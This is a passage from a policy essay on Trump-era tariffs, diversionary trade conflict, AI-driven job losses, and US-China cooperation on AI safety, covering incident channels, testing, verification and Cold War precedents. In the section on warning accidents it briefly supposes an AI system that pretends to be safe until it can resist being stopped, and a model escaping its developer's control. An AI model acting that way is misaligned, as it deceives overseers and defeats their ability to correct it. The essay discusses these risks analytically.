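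Through 2023, the three policies together raised the share of working-age people with jobs in the average zone by about 0.06 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Protected companies' sales rose, but at least half of the increase came from higher prices. These companies also increased their spending on machinery by considerably more than their spending on wages. If companies respond the same way in the coming years, a tariff meant to save jobs could speed up automation.

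Import tariffs raised Trump's share of the two-party vote by about 0.81 percentage points in the average commuting zone across the 2020 and 2024 elections, and retaliatory tariffs lowered it by only 0.07 points. The gain was about 1.07 points in zones that had suffered most from Chinese competition in the 2000s and 0.46 points elsewhere. Autor and colleagues calculate that without the trade war Trump would have lost Michigan and Wisconsin in 2024 and won Pennsylvania by only about 4,000 votes.

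That calculation is uncertain because the standard error implies that the gain from import tariffs could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.5 points. At the low end, neither state would have had a different winner. The method also compares zones with each other, so it cannot detect effects that were the same everywhere. If the tariffs raised prices and annoyed voters nationwide, the national gain would be smaller than the comparison suggests.

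Voters don't seem to have been misled about the tariffs' economic effects. People in protected zones were no more likely than others to say that their household income had risen. In a national poll in August 2019, 86% of Republican voters agreed that the United States had to confront China over trade, and 60% agreed that American consumers paid for the tariffs. Autor and colleagues conclude that many voters rewarded the confrontation itself. This is the study's most important result for diversion, because it means that a tariff can help a government politically without helping anyone find work. The political gain was much smaller than the typical 3.5-point crisis rally in Baker and Oneal's data, but it lasted through the next two presidential elections.

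The 2018 tariffs meet only part of the test for diversion. Tariffs on Chinese goods accounted for about 95% of the protection that American industries received by the end of 2019, and many voters already blamed China for lost jobs. Places that had been hit hard by Chinese competition got more than twice as much protection as the rest. But any tariff on Chinese goods, including one imposed purely for security, would mostly protect places that compete with China, so this pattern is weak evidence of motive. The timing also doesn't fit diversion, because unemployment was about 4% and falling when the trade war began, and Trump had complained about foreign trade since the 1980s. He seems to have confronted a rival to win votes, but without the sudden trouble at home that would make it diversion.

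### Which tariffs stand in December 2026

In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on nearly every trading partner and justified them by declaring an economic emergency. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law did not allow the tariffs, and the administration has since been rebuilding them under other laws. The table combines York and Durante's list with reports of later proposals.

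| Law | What it requires | Tariffs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers act (IEEPA) | A national emergency | 10% to 50% on nearly all partners | Ended by the Supreme Court on February 20, 2026 |
| Section 122 | A balance-of-payments problem; 150 days at most | 10% on nearly all partners | Expired July 24, 2026 |
| Section 232 | A threat to national security | 50% on steel, aluminum and copper, 25% on cars, up to 100% on patented drugs, and others | In force |
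| Section 301, forced labor | Unfair foreign practices | 10% or 12.5% on 60 partners | In force since July 24, 2026 |
| Section 301, Brazil | Unfair foreign practices | 25% | In force since July 22, 2026; changes proposed |
| Section 301, excess capacity | Unfair foreign practices | 15% to 35% on 14 economies | Proposed November 25, 2026 |
| Section 338 | Discrimination against American trade | 50% on some Canadian goods | Scheduled for August 22, 2026, and modified from September 15 |
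| Section 201 | A surge of imports that injures an industry | 25% on quartz surfaces in the first year | In force since August 15, 2026 |

Section 338 is part of the Smoot-Hawley law. The forced-labor tariffs apply less widely than their formal scope suggests, because exemptions cover 65% of the affected imports and only 17% are charged the full rate, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), whose figures leave out China and Brazil. Rainey (2026) reports in *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries* that the average American tariff is about 12%, and that York expects the proposed round to push it back toward its earlier level of just over 14%.

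The timing of the new tariffs follows a court ruling and legal deadlines. The administration opened its forced-labor investigations on March 12, three weeks after the Supreme Court's ruling. The resulting tariffs took effect on July 24, the day the temporary ones expired, according to Holland & Knight's *And the (Tariff) Beat Goes On* (2026). The excess-capacity proposals came three weeks after the midterm elections, in which Republicans lost both houses of Congress and about two-thirds of voters said that Trump's policies had made the economy worse. A president using tariffs to win those elections would have announced the proposals earlier, and Bloomberg's *Trump extends 10% tariff baseline in broad use of trade powers* (2026) noted in July that the tariffs were unpopular at home. They may still please his own party's voters, whose support Morgan and Bickers thought mattered most to a president.

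The choice of targets looks like bargaining. The 14 economies include Japan, South Korea and the European Union, all close partners. Vietnam faces the highest proposed rate, 35%, compared with 20% for China, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). The rates for Vietnam, India and Singapore would drop to 20%, 17% and 10% if those countries signed trade agreements. The administration proposed extra tariffs on Brazil after trade talks stalled. However, Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effective Tariff Rates and Revenues* (2026) reports that importers paid a higher rate on goods from China in May, 23.4%, than on goods from any other major partner, though some of that dates from the earlier trade war.

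The tariffs also seem to have other motives. The administration wants to replace the revenue it lost through the Supreme Court's ruling, and American industry groups have backed the new proposals, according to EconoTimes' *US trade groups back proposed tariffs on excess production* (2026). Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, justified the proposals by saying that foreign overproduction damages American manufacturing. Gundermann (2026), in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, thinks the tariffs will hurt efforts to reduce overproduction, but a government can sincerely believe in a badly designed tariff.

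The tariffs of 2026 do not look like a response to AI. The proposals even exempt semiconductors and other high-tech goods from Taiwan and South Korea that American companies need to build AI data centers. A president who wanted to slow the replacement of office workers would tax those goods. The tariffs are therefore weak evidence that AI job losses lead to trade conflict, but they show how easily a president who wanted a trade conflict could start one. A diversionary tariff would come within weeks of widely reported AI layoffs and target a disliked rival that sells neither the AI software nor anything the laid-off workers used to make.

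### Why a tariff does little for a job lost to software

In the invented town from the previous section, an insurer replaced 300 claims handlers with software and moved 40 jobs to Manila. A tariff would not bring back any of the 340 jobs, because it is a tax on goods crossing the border. Nothing crossed the border when software replaced the 300 handlers, and the workers in Manila send back phone calls and documents, which customs officers do not tax. Since 1998, members of the World Trade Organization have repeatedly promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions.

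The tariff might create factory jobs elsewhere, but the evidence from 2018 suggests it would create few. A fifty-year-old claims handler would also have to move, retrain and probably accept lower pay to take one of those jobs. York and Durante estimate that current and scheduled tariffs will reduce total hours worked in the long run by the equivalent of 345,000 full-time jobs, because higher prices reduce what people can buy with an hour's pay.

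Since voters rewarded the 2018 tariffs without expecting higher incomes, a tariff with no economic benefit might still help a leader politically. But the reward was largest where Chinese competition had destroyed jobs, and graduates who lose office work to an American chatbot have not lost it to China. In Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment, stories about trade also influenced people with postgraduate degrees much less than others. A tariff would probably win fewer votes among people displaced by AI than it did among furniture workers.

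A government that wanted to act against foreigners over AI would have more relevant measures available, and several already exist:

- **Taxes on digital services.** France has taxed the revenue of large digital companies since 2019, and Britain since 2020. Both taxes fall mainly on activities such as online advertising, social media and marketplaces, not on AI that replaces workers, but a government could extend them. It would risk a quarrel with Washington. In April 2026 Trump threatened Britain with new tariffs over its tax, according to Baker Botts' *Trump Tariff Tracker* (2026).
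- **Limits on outsourcing.** American senators proposed two in 2025. One bill would put a 25% tax on payments to foreigners for services that benefit American consumers. The other would discourage companies from moving call centers abroad and make them tell callers when they are talking to an AI. Neither became law that year.
- **Limits on visas.** The $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas is the clearest example. It can reduce competition for the programming jobs that remain, but not the number of jobs that software takes.
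- **Bans on foreign AI.** Italy blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025 over privacy, and Australia banned it from government devices over security soon afterward. China does not allow ChatGPT.

None of the bans was about jobs. A ban could protect workers only if it removed the software that was replacing them and no domestic product took its place. If the United States banned Chinese models, American employers would mostly switch to American ones. The Philippines has no comparable AI industry, so a ban on foreign models could slow the replacement of workers there. But it could not stop an American bank from replacing a Manila call center with AI run in the United States.

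### Whether a trade conflict makes war likelier

It is hard to tell whether trade prevents war, because each affects the other and friendly neighbors tend both to trade more and to fight less. To address this problem, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, studied air freight, which became cheaper from the 1960s and helped some pairs of countries much more than others because of geography. Lithuania and Iraq, which are about 14,000 kilometers apart by sea but under 3,000 by direct air route, had more to gain than Germany and Norway, which already had a short sea route. Feng and colleagues used only the growth in trade that came from this difference, and compared it with military conflicts between 1962 and 2014.

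The four researchers found that more trade made conflict less likely and less intense. One of them, Christopher Meissner, helped write *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It estimates that each doubling of trade between two countries lowers the probability of militarized conflict by roughly 30%. The researchers got a similar result from the Soviet Union's opening of its airspace in 1985, which suddenly shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia.

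If the effect works the same way in reverse, a fall in trade raises the risk according to

$$p_{\text{after}} = p_{\text{before}} \times 0.7^{\log_2(T_{\text{after}}/T_{\text{before}})}$$

where $T$ is the amount of trade. For two countries with a 1% yearly risk of a dispute, halving their trade would raise it to about 1.4%, the same increase that Zeigler and colleagues found in recessions. A 30% fall, similar to the drop in American exports to the countries that retaliated against Smoot-Hawley, would raise the risk to about 1.2%, or one extra dispute every 500 years for each pair. Most tariffs reduce trade by less than that, partly because companies find ways around them.

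Evidence from trade that grew slowly as flights became cheaper may not be a good guide to what happens when a government cuts off trade in anger. A tariff also humiliates the other side and can lead to retaliation, so the danger could be greater than the formula implies. However, Zeng argues in *Microchips and sneakers* that trade can weaken peace when it helps a country grow strong enough to use force later. How much this matters depends on the balance of power and the military value of the traded goods, so losing trade in sneakers would be more dangerous than losing trade in advanced chips. Governments can also use dependence as a weapon, as China has by restricting exports of rare earths, so reducing trade in a few sensitive goods could make a country safer.

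The result from Aizenman and colleagues suggests the opposite effect in the short run. If leaders use tariffs where they might once have used military force, trade conflict could replace some armed conflict, even as it weakens the economic reasons for peace. Both effects matter most between the United States and China, since the two countries account for half of the roughly $334 billion in yearly trade that the past decade's hostility has put at risk. Their governments have so far kept negotiating through the trade war. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the current trade truce expires on January 10, 2027.

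## How blame and trade conflict could damage cooperation on AI safety

The Trump administration held its first official talks with China on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes the talks as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, speaks for the US on both trade and AI. A tariff dispute could therefore quickly affect cooperation on AI safety, but the damage would depend on how much the two countries were cooperating beforehand.

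### What cooperation exists in late 2026

Biden administration officials met Chinese officials once to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and issued no joint statement. At a summit in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start official talks (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). At their September summit in Washington, they set up a continuing dialogue and promised a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count. In mid-November the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

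Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", a vague phrase.

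The military promise extends one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that this was easy to agree on because neither leader would have given that decision to a machine. The Shenzhen promise covers more, since armies already use AI to find ordinary targets. But Bessent said it applies to "major" operations, and neither government can check whether the other is keeping it.

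Other countries take part in wider forms of cooperation:

| Form | Who takes part | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes, launched in 2024 | Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China | Joint tests of AI models, and comparisons of testing methods |
| Summits at Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) | Most countries with large AI industries, including China | Declarations, and voluntary safety promises from companies |
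| International AI Safety Report | About 100 independent experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | Full reports on the scientific evidence in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| United Nations bodies | All member states | A scientific panel of 40 experts, and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

None of these arrangements limits what a government or company may build. American support for them has also weakened for reasons other than job losses. The United States refused to sign the Paris declaration and voted against the appointment of the UN panel's members. A trade conflict would therefore do the most damage by preventing stronger agreements, such as joint testing of dangerous models before their release. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue with China would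 cover how to assess models before deployment.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Trump mostly treats limits on AI as a question of who is ahead. Two days after the September summit's main meeting, he said that people who wanted to slow AI were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", according to the Al Jazeera report *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He compared their warnings to "hoaxes" about global warming and Russia. Asked about working with China, he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Before the meeting, he had posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence, his preferred name for AI, "exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). In Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

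Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). In Shenzhen, he urged the two governments to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

These statements are good evidence that China's leader is willing to discuss the risks with Washington. They are weaker evidence that China would accept burdensome limits, because a country that is behind has an obvious interest in asking the country ahead to slow down. Trump has agreed to more than his speeches suggest. The two governments use different names for their dialogue, which is the Super Intelligence Dialogue in the American text and the AI Dialogue in the Chinese text, according to *U.S. And China Vow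 Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

### Talks suspended over something else

China has repeatedly stopped talks on one subject to protest another. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended talks on climate change, drugs and several other subjects, and canceled meetings between military officials. In November 2023 China and the United States began talks on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, but China suspended them in July 2024 because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

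Governments cancel talks because doing so doesn't reduce their exports or risk lives. It hurts the other side most when that side wanted the talks more. Washington had pressed for both the climate and the arms-control talks. On AI, Beijing has asked for cooperation more eagerly than Trump has, so if Beijing walked out of AI talks, it would put less pressure on him than canceling the earlier talks put on Biden.

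Both precedents concern Taiwan, which matters more to Beijing than any tariff. China answered the American tariffs of 2025 mainly with its own tariffs and limits on rare earth exports, and there were no official AI talks to suspend at the time. The claim that China would suspend AI talks over a tariff is therefore partly conjecture. The way the current talks are arranged makes it more plausible, because canceling a round of trade negotiations would also cancel the AI discussion.

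Even a short suspension of talks could leave a draft agreement on testing out of date. Biden and Xi agreed to resume the climate talks in November 2022, after a little more than three months. In August 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union were about to announce talks on limiting nuclear weapons when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. Those talks opened almost fifteen months later, partly because the new president, Richard Nixon, was in no hurry. Studies cited in McGuire's article found that the abilities of leading AI models were doubling every four months. If that continues, they would nearly double during a gap like the one in 2022 and grow about thirteenfold during one like that of 1968.

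### Limits on AI as surrender

A leader who has blamed a foreign country for lost jobs will find it hard to sign an agreement with that country. Opponents can ask why the president is restricting American companies to please the people who supposedly took American jobs. Biden kept the tariffs he had criticized partly for fear of looking weak, and a president who agreed to limit AI could face a similar attack.

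The SALT II treaty, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, is a close precedent. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in 1979. American critics said it locked in a Soviet advantage, and Ronald Reagan campaigned against it. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the Senate never held it.

This kind of attack may work even better against limits on AI. According to AI Frontiers, countries used to tolerate being behind in an arms race. China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700 American ones. With AI, many policymakers believe the leading country could stay ahead forever, so a small concession can look like losing everything. Americans have also misjudged such races before. In the 1950s, many believed the Soviet Union had far more bombers, and then far more missiles, than it did.

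Some American politicians already talk about China in terms that leave little room for a deal. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called it "our foremost enemy" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). That hostility has nothing to do with unemployment. Job losses could lead more voters to share it, but they would also lead more voters to want AI to slow down, and those voters might not see a limit on AI as surrender.

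Blame could also weaken safety rules at home. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that fierce rivalry leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety, and that companies are already visibly doing so. A government that has told voters it is racing a foreign thief will probably be less willing to make its own companies wait for safety test results.

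### Chip controls, retaliation and technical contact

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI training chips to China. On November 16, 2026, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department extended the limits to Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies must now identify who is using them, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Sellers also need more licenses to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Bessent says the H200, one of Nvidia's less advanced AI chips, is still the best China can buy with a license, and that China has ordered few of them.

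These controls began for reasons of national security when unemployment was low, so they are not diversionary. But a president looking for a confrontation would find them already in place, popular in Congress and easy to tighten. A ban on chips would also sound more relevant to jobs lost to AI than a tariff on shoes, even though it would not bring those jobs back.

Trade restrictions usually provoke retaliation. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. It threatened unspecified countermeasures again in November 2026, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026). The Chinese delegation also used part of the 2024 safety talks in Geneva to complain about the chip controls. In September 2026 negotiators kept the controls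 out of the AI discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). That probably made the incident channel easier to agree on.

Controls aimed at companies can cut off scientists by accident. In 2019 the United States restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei. The New York-based Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers then barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals, but reversed the ban within days, after American officials clarified the rules. A more lasting restriction affects the science and technology agreement that the United States and China first signed in 1979. It lapsed in 2024, and when the two governments renewed it that December, they limited it to basic research and excluded sensitive technologies. Researchers could still work together on earthquakes, but a joint study of how AI models behave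 would be harder to fit within the agreement.

Trump gives the American lead in AI as his reason not to cooperate, which weakens the argument by supporters of the controls that a bigger lead would give the United States time to be careful. The controls could also reduce Washington's influence over Chinese AI in the long run. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) say that more restrictions will only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency, and that China has formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. If those countries adopted Chinese chips and software, any safety standard agreed only among American allies would cover less of the world's AI.

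### Mistrust and verification

Each government would want to check that the other was keeping an agreement, which is hard to do with AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explain why. Unlike a missile silo, which is visible from space and has only one use, a data center can run hospital software and weapons software on the same machines. Inspectors would have to look deeply into military and commercial secrets to tell the two kinds of software apart.

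A simple model shows how a trade quarrel could make this worse. Suppose a government gains $G$ if both sides keep a limit on AI and loses $L$ if the other side cheats without getting caught. Let $p$ be its estimate of the chance that the other side will try to cheat, and $d$ the chance that inspections would catch it. If cheating comes to light, both sides drop the agreement and are back where they started. Signing is worthwhile when

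$$(1-p)\,G > p\,(1-d)\,L$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a government gains 10 from an agreement if the other side complies and loses 50 if the other side cheats undetected. If it sees a 20% chance of cheating, it should sign as long as inspections would catch more than 20% of attempts. If months of hostile speeches and tariffs raise its estimate to 35%, inspections must catch more than about 63%. The added distrust alone means inspections must be about three times as effective, at a time when neither side wants to let the other's inspectors in.

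Mistrust also limited the nuclear test ban. In the early 1960s the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check for secret underground tests, but the Soviet Union feared spying and offered two or three. They could not agree, so the treaty they signed in 1963 banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance.

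Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" to get around the problem. Leading states and companies would agree on standards, such as special hardware or watermarks, that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Companies would join partly because outsiders would lose access to profitable markets. A trade war would weaken this incentive before anyone had tried the proposal. If the United States and China had already shut out each other's AI companies, a Chinese company would lose no American sales by ignoring the standards.

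### Blame after an AI accident

No AI accident has yet been serious enough to set governments against each other, so part of this route is conjecture. The closest precedent is the Covid-19 pandemic, which also fits the whole argument, from trouble at home to damaged cooperation, better than any other recent case. In January 2020 Trump publicly thanked China for its openness about the virus. By April American unemployment was nearly 15%, he was facing an election in November, and he was blaming China for the pandemic. That month he halted American funding for the World Health Organization, which he accused of favoring Beijing, and in July he gave formal notice that the United States would leave.

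The case does not prove diversion. The outbreak began in China, Chinese officials had concealed information about it, and Trump had distrusted international organizations for years. He also kept the trade agreement he had signed with China that January, so the quarrel did not end all cooperation. But unemployment coincided with blame directed abroad, and in the middle of the pandemic, an organization that countries needed to fight it lost its largest funder's support.

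After an AI accident, it might be harder to establish who was responsible. If a power grid fails after an AI system acts on corrupted data, the cause could be a software fault, a criminal, or another government. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who also helped write the article on six ways AI could cause a war, notes that attackers can keep sabotage and cyberattacks covert, and that leaders act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. Bessent already says that people are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. People who had heard for a year that China took their jobs would probably find Chinese sabotage easy to believe.

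The planned incident channel is meant for this situation, but it will help only if the other government answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defense secretary asked to speak to the Chinese defense minister that day, and China declined.

An accident can also improve cooperation. In April 1986, the Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments adopted a convention requiring them to notify one another of nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders. The radiation was measurable and clearly came from one place, so there was little to dispute. An AI failure, however, might leave no evidence that both sides would accept.

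### A tariff arrives before a testing agreement

Suppose the United States and China are six weeks from signing an agreement on testing advanced AI models. American unemployment has climbed to 9%, mostly among office workers, and the president is behind in the polls. Some American employers have replaced staff with Chinese models that anyone can download for free. The president announces a 30% tariff on Chinese goods and says China has used its software to take American jobs.

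China responds with its own tariffs and cancels the next round of trade talks, where AI negotiators had planned to settle the details of inspections. In Washington, senators ask why the president would allow Chinese inspectors into American laboratories after accusing China of stealing jobs. The president imposed the tariff to show anger at China, and defending the agreement would weaken that message. In Beijing, officials start to suspect that American testers would use what they learned to justify new chip controls. Each government now thinks the other is more likely to cheat, so the inspections that seemed good enough in the spring no longer seem sufficient.

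The draft agreement has four parts, which would not all suffer equally.

| Part of the draft | What it needs | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about serious incidents | Someone to answer on each side | Survives, though messages may go unanswered at the worst moments |
| A shared list of dangerous abilities to test for | Published science | Survives through scientists and third countries |
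| Tests of each side's own models, with an exchange of results | Belief that the results are honest | Testing continues at home, but the exchange stops |
| Visits by the other side's inspectors | Access to secrets, and leaders willing to defend it | Stops first and returns last |

The parts of cooperation that survive help a government even if the other side gives nothing in return. A warning that a model has escaped its developer's control is useful even from a rival, and sending one can stop the other side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Tests for dangerous abilities also protect the country that runs them. Inspections depend on reciprocity, because each side admits foreign inspectors only in exchange for the same access in the other country.

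A tariff imposed just before the two governments signed an agreement would do much more harm than the same tariff a year later. Once they had signed, ending the agreement would require someone to decide to leave it, and after a year officials would have jobs and routines built around it. Reagan had opposed SALT II and the Senate never approved it, yet the United States kept within its main limits until 1986. The Soviet Union mostly did too, although each country accused the other of violations.

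The outcome could also be milder. A president who wants a quarrel without a crisis might protect the AI talks, because a later agreement would be a success to show voters. The link between trade and AI could then help, since the incident channel came out of summits held largely to manage the trade dispute, and the two leaders would probably revive both sets of talks together. AsiaOne reports that the future of the current tariff truce will probably depend on a meeting in Miami in mid-December, although BigGo Finance says the two leaders have already agreed to extend it.

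A diversionary tariff might also fall on friendly countries. The proposed American tariffs of November 2026 cover Japan, South Korea and the European Union, all founding members of the network of safety institutes. But technical staff at the institutes can keep comparing test results during a trade dispute. The United States put tariffs on nearly all of the network's members in April 2025, and several of them published joint tests of AI agents three months later.

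### Cooperation between enemies

The Cold War showed that hostile governments can cooperate on shared dangers. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, an arrangement close to what Bessent has proposed for AI. In May 1972 Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's main port while Soviet ships were using it. Brezhnev still received him in Moscow two weeks later to sign the treaty on strategic weapons.

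More recent evidence points the same way. Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine. It stopped inspections and data exchanges but said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. In November 2024, four months after China suspended arms-control talks, Xi and Biden still reached their understanding on nuclear weapons and AI.

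Scientists from rival countries have kept talking during worse periods of tension than these. In April 2025, when American tariffs on Chinese goods stood at 145%, more than 100 people from eleven countries, including researchers from American companies and Chinese institutes, met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. In 1986, while the United States and the Soviet Union were still arguing over how to verify a nuclear test ban, a private American environmental group arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. The experiment did not depend on the American government, so it could go ahead while official talks were stuck.

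The events of November 2026 are the most direct test so far of whether trade conflict damages cooperation on AI safety. The United States tightened its chip controls on Monday, China threatened countermeasures on Tuesday, and on Thursday Trump and Xi met warmly and agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes them holding hands while the chip dispute remained unresolved. This is good evidence that a serious quarrel over technology need not stop all cooperation. It is weaker evidence about cooperation that requires concessions, because the promise required neither country to change anything the other could observe.

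The Cold War is a less reassuring precedent for two reasons. Satellites let each side count the other's missile launchers without asking permission, and nothing comparable exists for AI models. Cold War leaders could also keep hostility separate from negotiations. Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger negotiated with the Soviet ambassador largely in secret, and Nixon was not asking voters to blame the Soviet Union for their lost jobs. Diversion works only if the hostility is public, so it interferes with diplomacy more than a rivalry that officials prefer to manage quietly.

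### Whether job losses could favor restraint

Mass unemployment might also help cooperation on AI safety. Fravel's history of China suggests that a government in trouble at home may settle with rivals because it needs calm abroad. Voters who lose their jobs to AI also have a reason to want less of it, and if there are such voters in enough countries, their governments may find it easier to agree on limits.

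*Automation and Its Discontents*, by Sterri and Skjelbred in the journal Philosophy of AI, develops the second idea furthest. It starts from an argument by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who think humanity may need a permanent ban on research into advanced AI. They argue that preventing small AI accidents could backfire, because the public will not support a ban until it has seen some harm. They suggest allowing accidents to happen and using them to win support for a ban.

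Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that a warning accident would prompt governments to act. The accident must be bad enough to alarm people but not so bad that it is too late to act, and companies can dismiss a small one as a glitch. A dangerous system might also pretend to be safe until it is powerful enough to stop, in which case there would be no warning accident. Job losses are more predictable and much harder to dismiss. They would bring in trade unions, and perhaps small businesses that expect AI to ruin them, which have more members than AI safety organizations do. If unemployment rose in many countries at once, labor movements could coordinate across borders and demand that governments sign and enforce a ban.

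The argument depends on how quickly AI displaces workers. If it happens gradually, many find other jobs, governments placate the rest with small concessions, and those left behind blame themselves for not retraining. Sterri and Skjelbred conclude that workers would need to suffer before they organized, so people who want a ban might have to support faster automation in the short run and oppose policies that soften it, such as taxes on AI or a universal basic income.

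They answer several objections to this uncomfortable conclusion:

- The strategy would harm people for an uncertain benefit. They grant that it is ethically dubious, but reply that society generally allows companies to replace workers with machines, whereas letting accidents happen is closer to terrorism.
- Slowing automation would be safer. They reply that there is little support for slowing it before workers feel threatened. A ban on using AI would also leave research going on, so the systems released when the ban ended would be more powerful and the shock greater.
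- The backlash would come too late, after AI was already dangerous. They reply that investors want products that earn money along the way, so large job losses should come before the most dangerous systems.

They also admit that rapid job losses could bring authoritarian governments to power, raise tensions between countries, and make nuclear war more likely. They don't show that the benefit outweighs these dangers, which are also the reason to worry about diversionary conflict. Faster job losses are supposed to do more to unite workers, but they would also give governments a stronger temptation to blame foreigners.

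There is little historical support for the idea that workers would unite across borders under that pressure. Before 1914, Europe's socialist parties promised one another to resist a war, but when it came, most of them, including the large German party, voted to fund it. Battiston and colleagues also found that it is hard to mobilize people over AI, and Americans in Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment were more likely to ask for import restrictions when the scenario involved a foreign country.

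Workers and safety researchers might also want different things. A claims handler wants the insurer to stop using the software, and would gain little from a ban on a model that a laboratory has built but never sold. A union could win limits on AI at work in one country without restricting the research that worries Sterri and Skjelbred, and its members might then demand tariffs on countries without such limits. Even with strong public support, an enforceable international ban would still face the verification problem.

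Popular pressure has encouraged restraint between rivals before, though. In June 1982, with American unemployment close to 10%, as many as a million people gathered in New York to demand that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their nuclear arsenals. That month, the Reagan administration opened talks with Moscow on reducing long-range missiles. Historians disagree about how much the movement influenced Reagan, and its members feared war more than unemployment. But the movement was harder to accuse of surrender because it asked both governments to stop together.

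The calls to slow AI in September 2026 also came from fear of the technology. The lawmakers and technology executives whom Trump dismissed were warning of a danger to humanity, and he and Xi announced the incident channel after weeks of such warnings. That fear seems a better basis for an agreement with a rival than anger about jobs, because both countries can share it without blaming each other.
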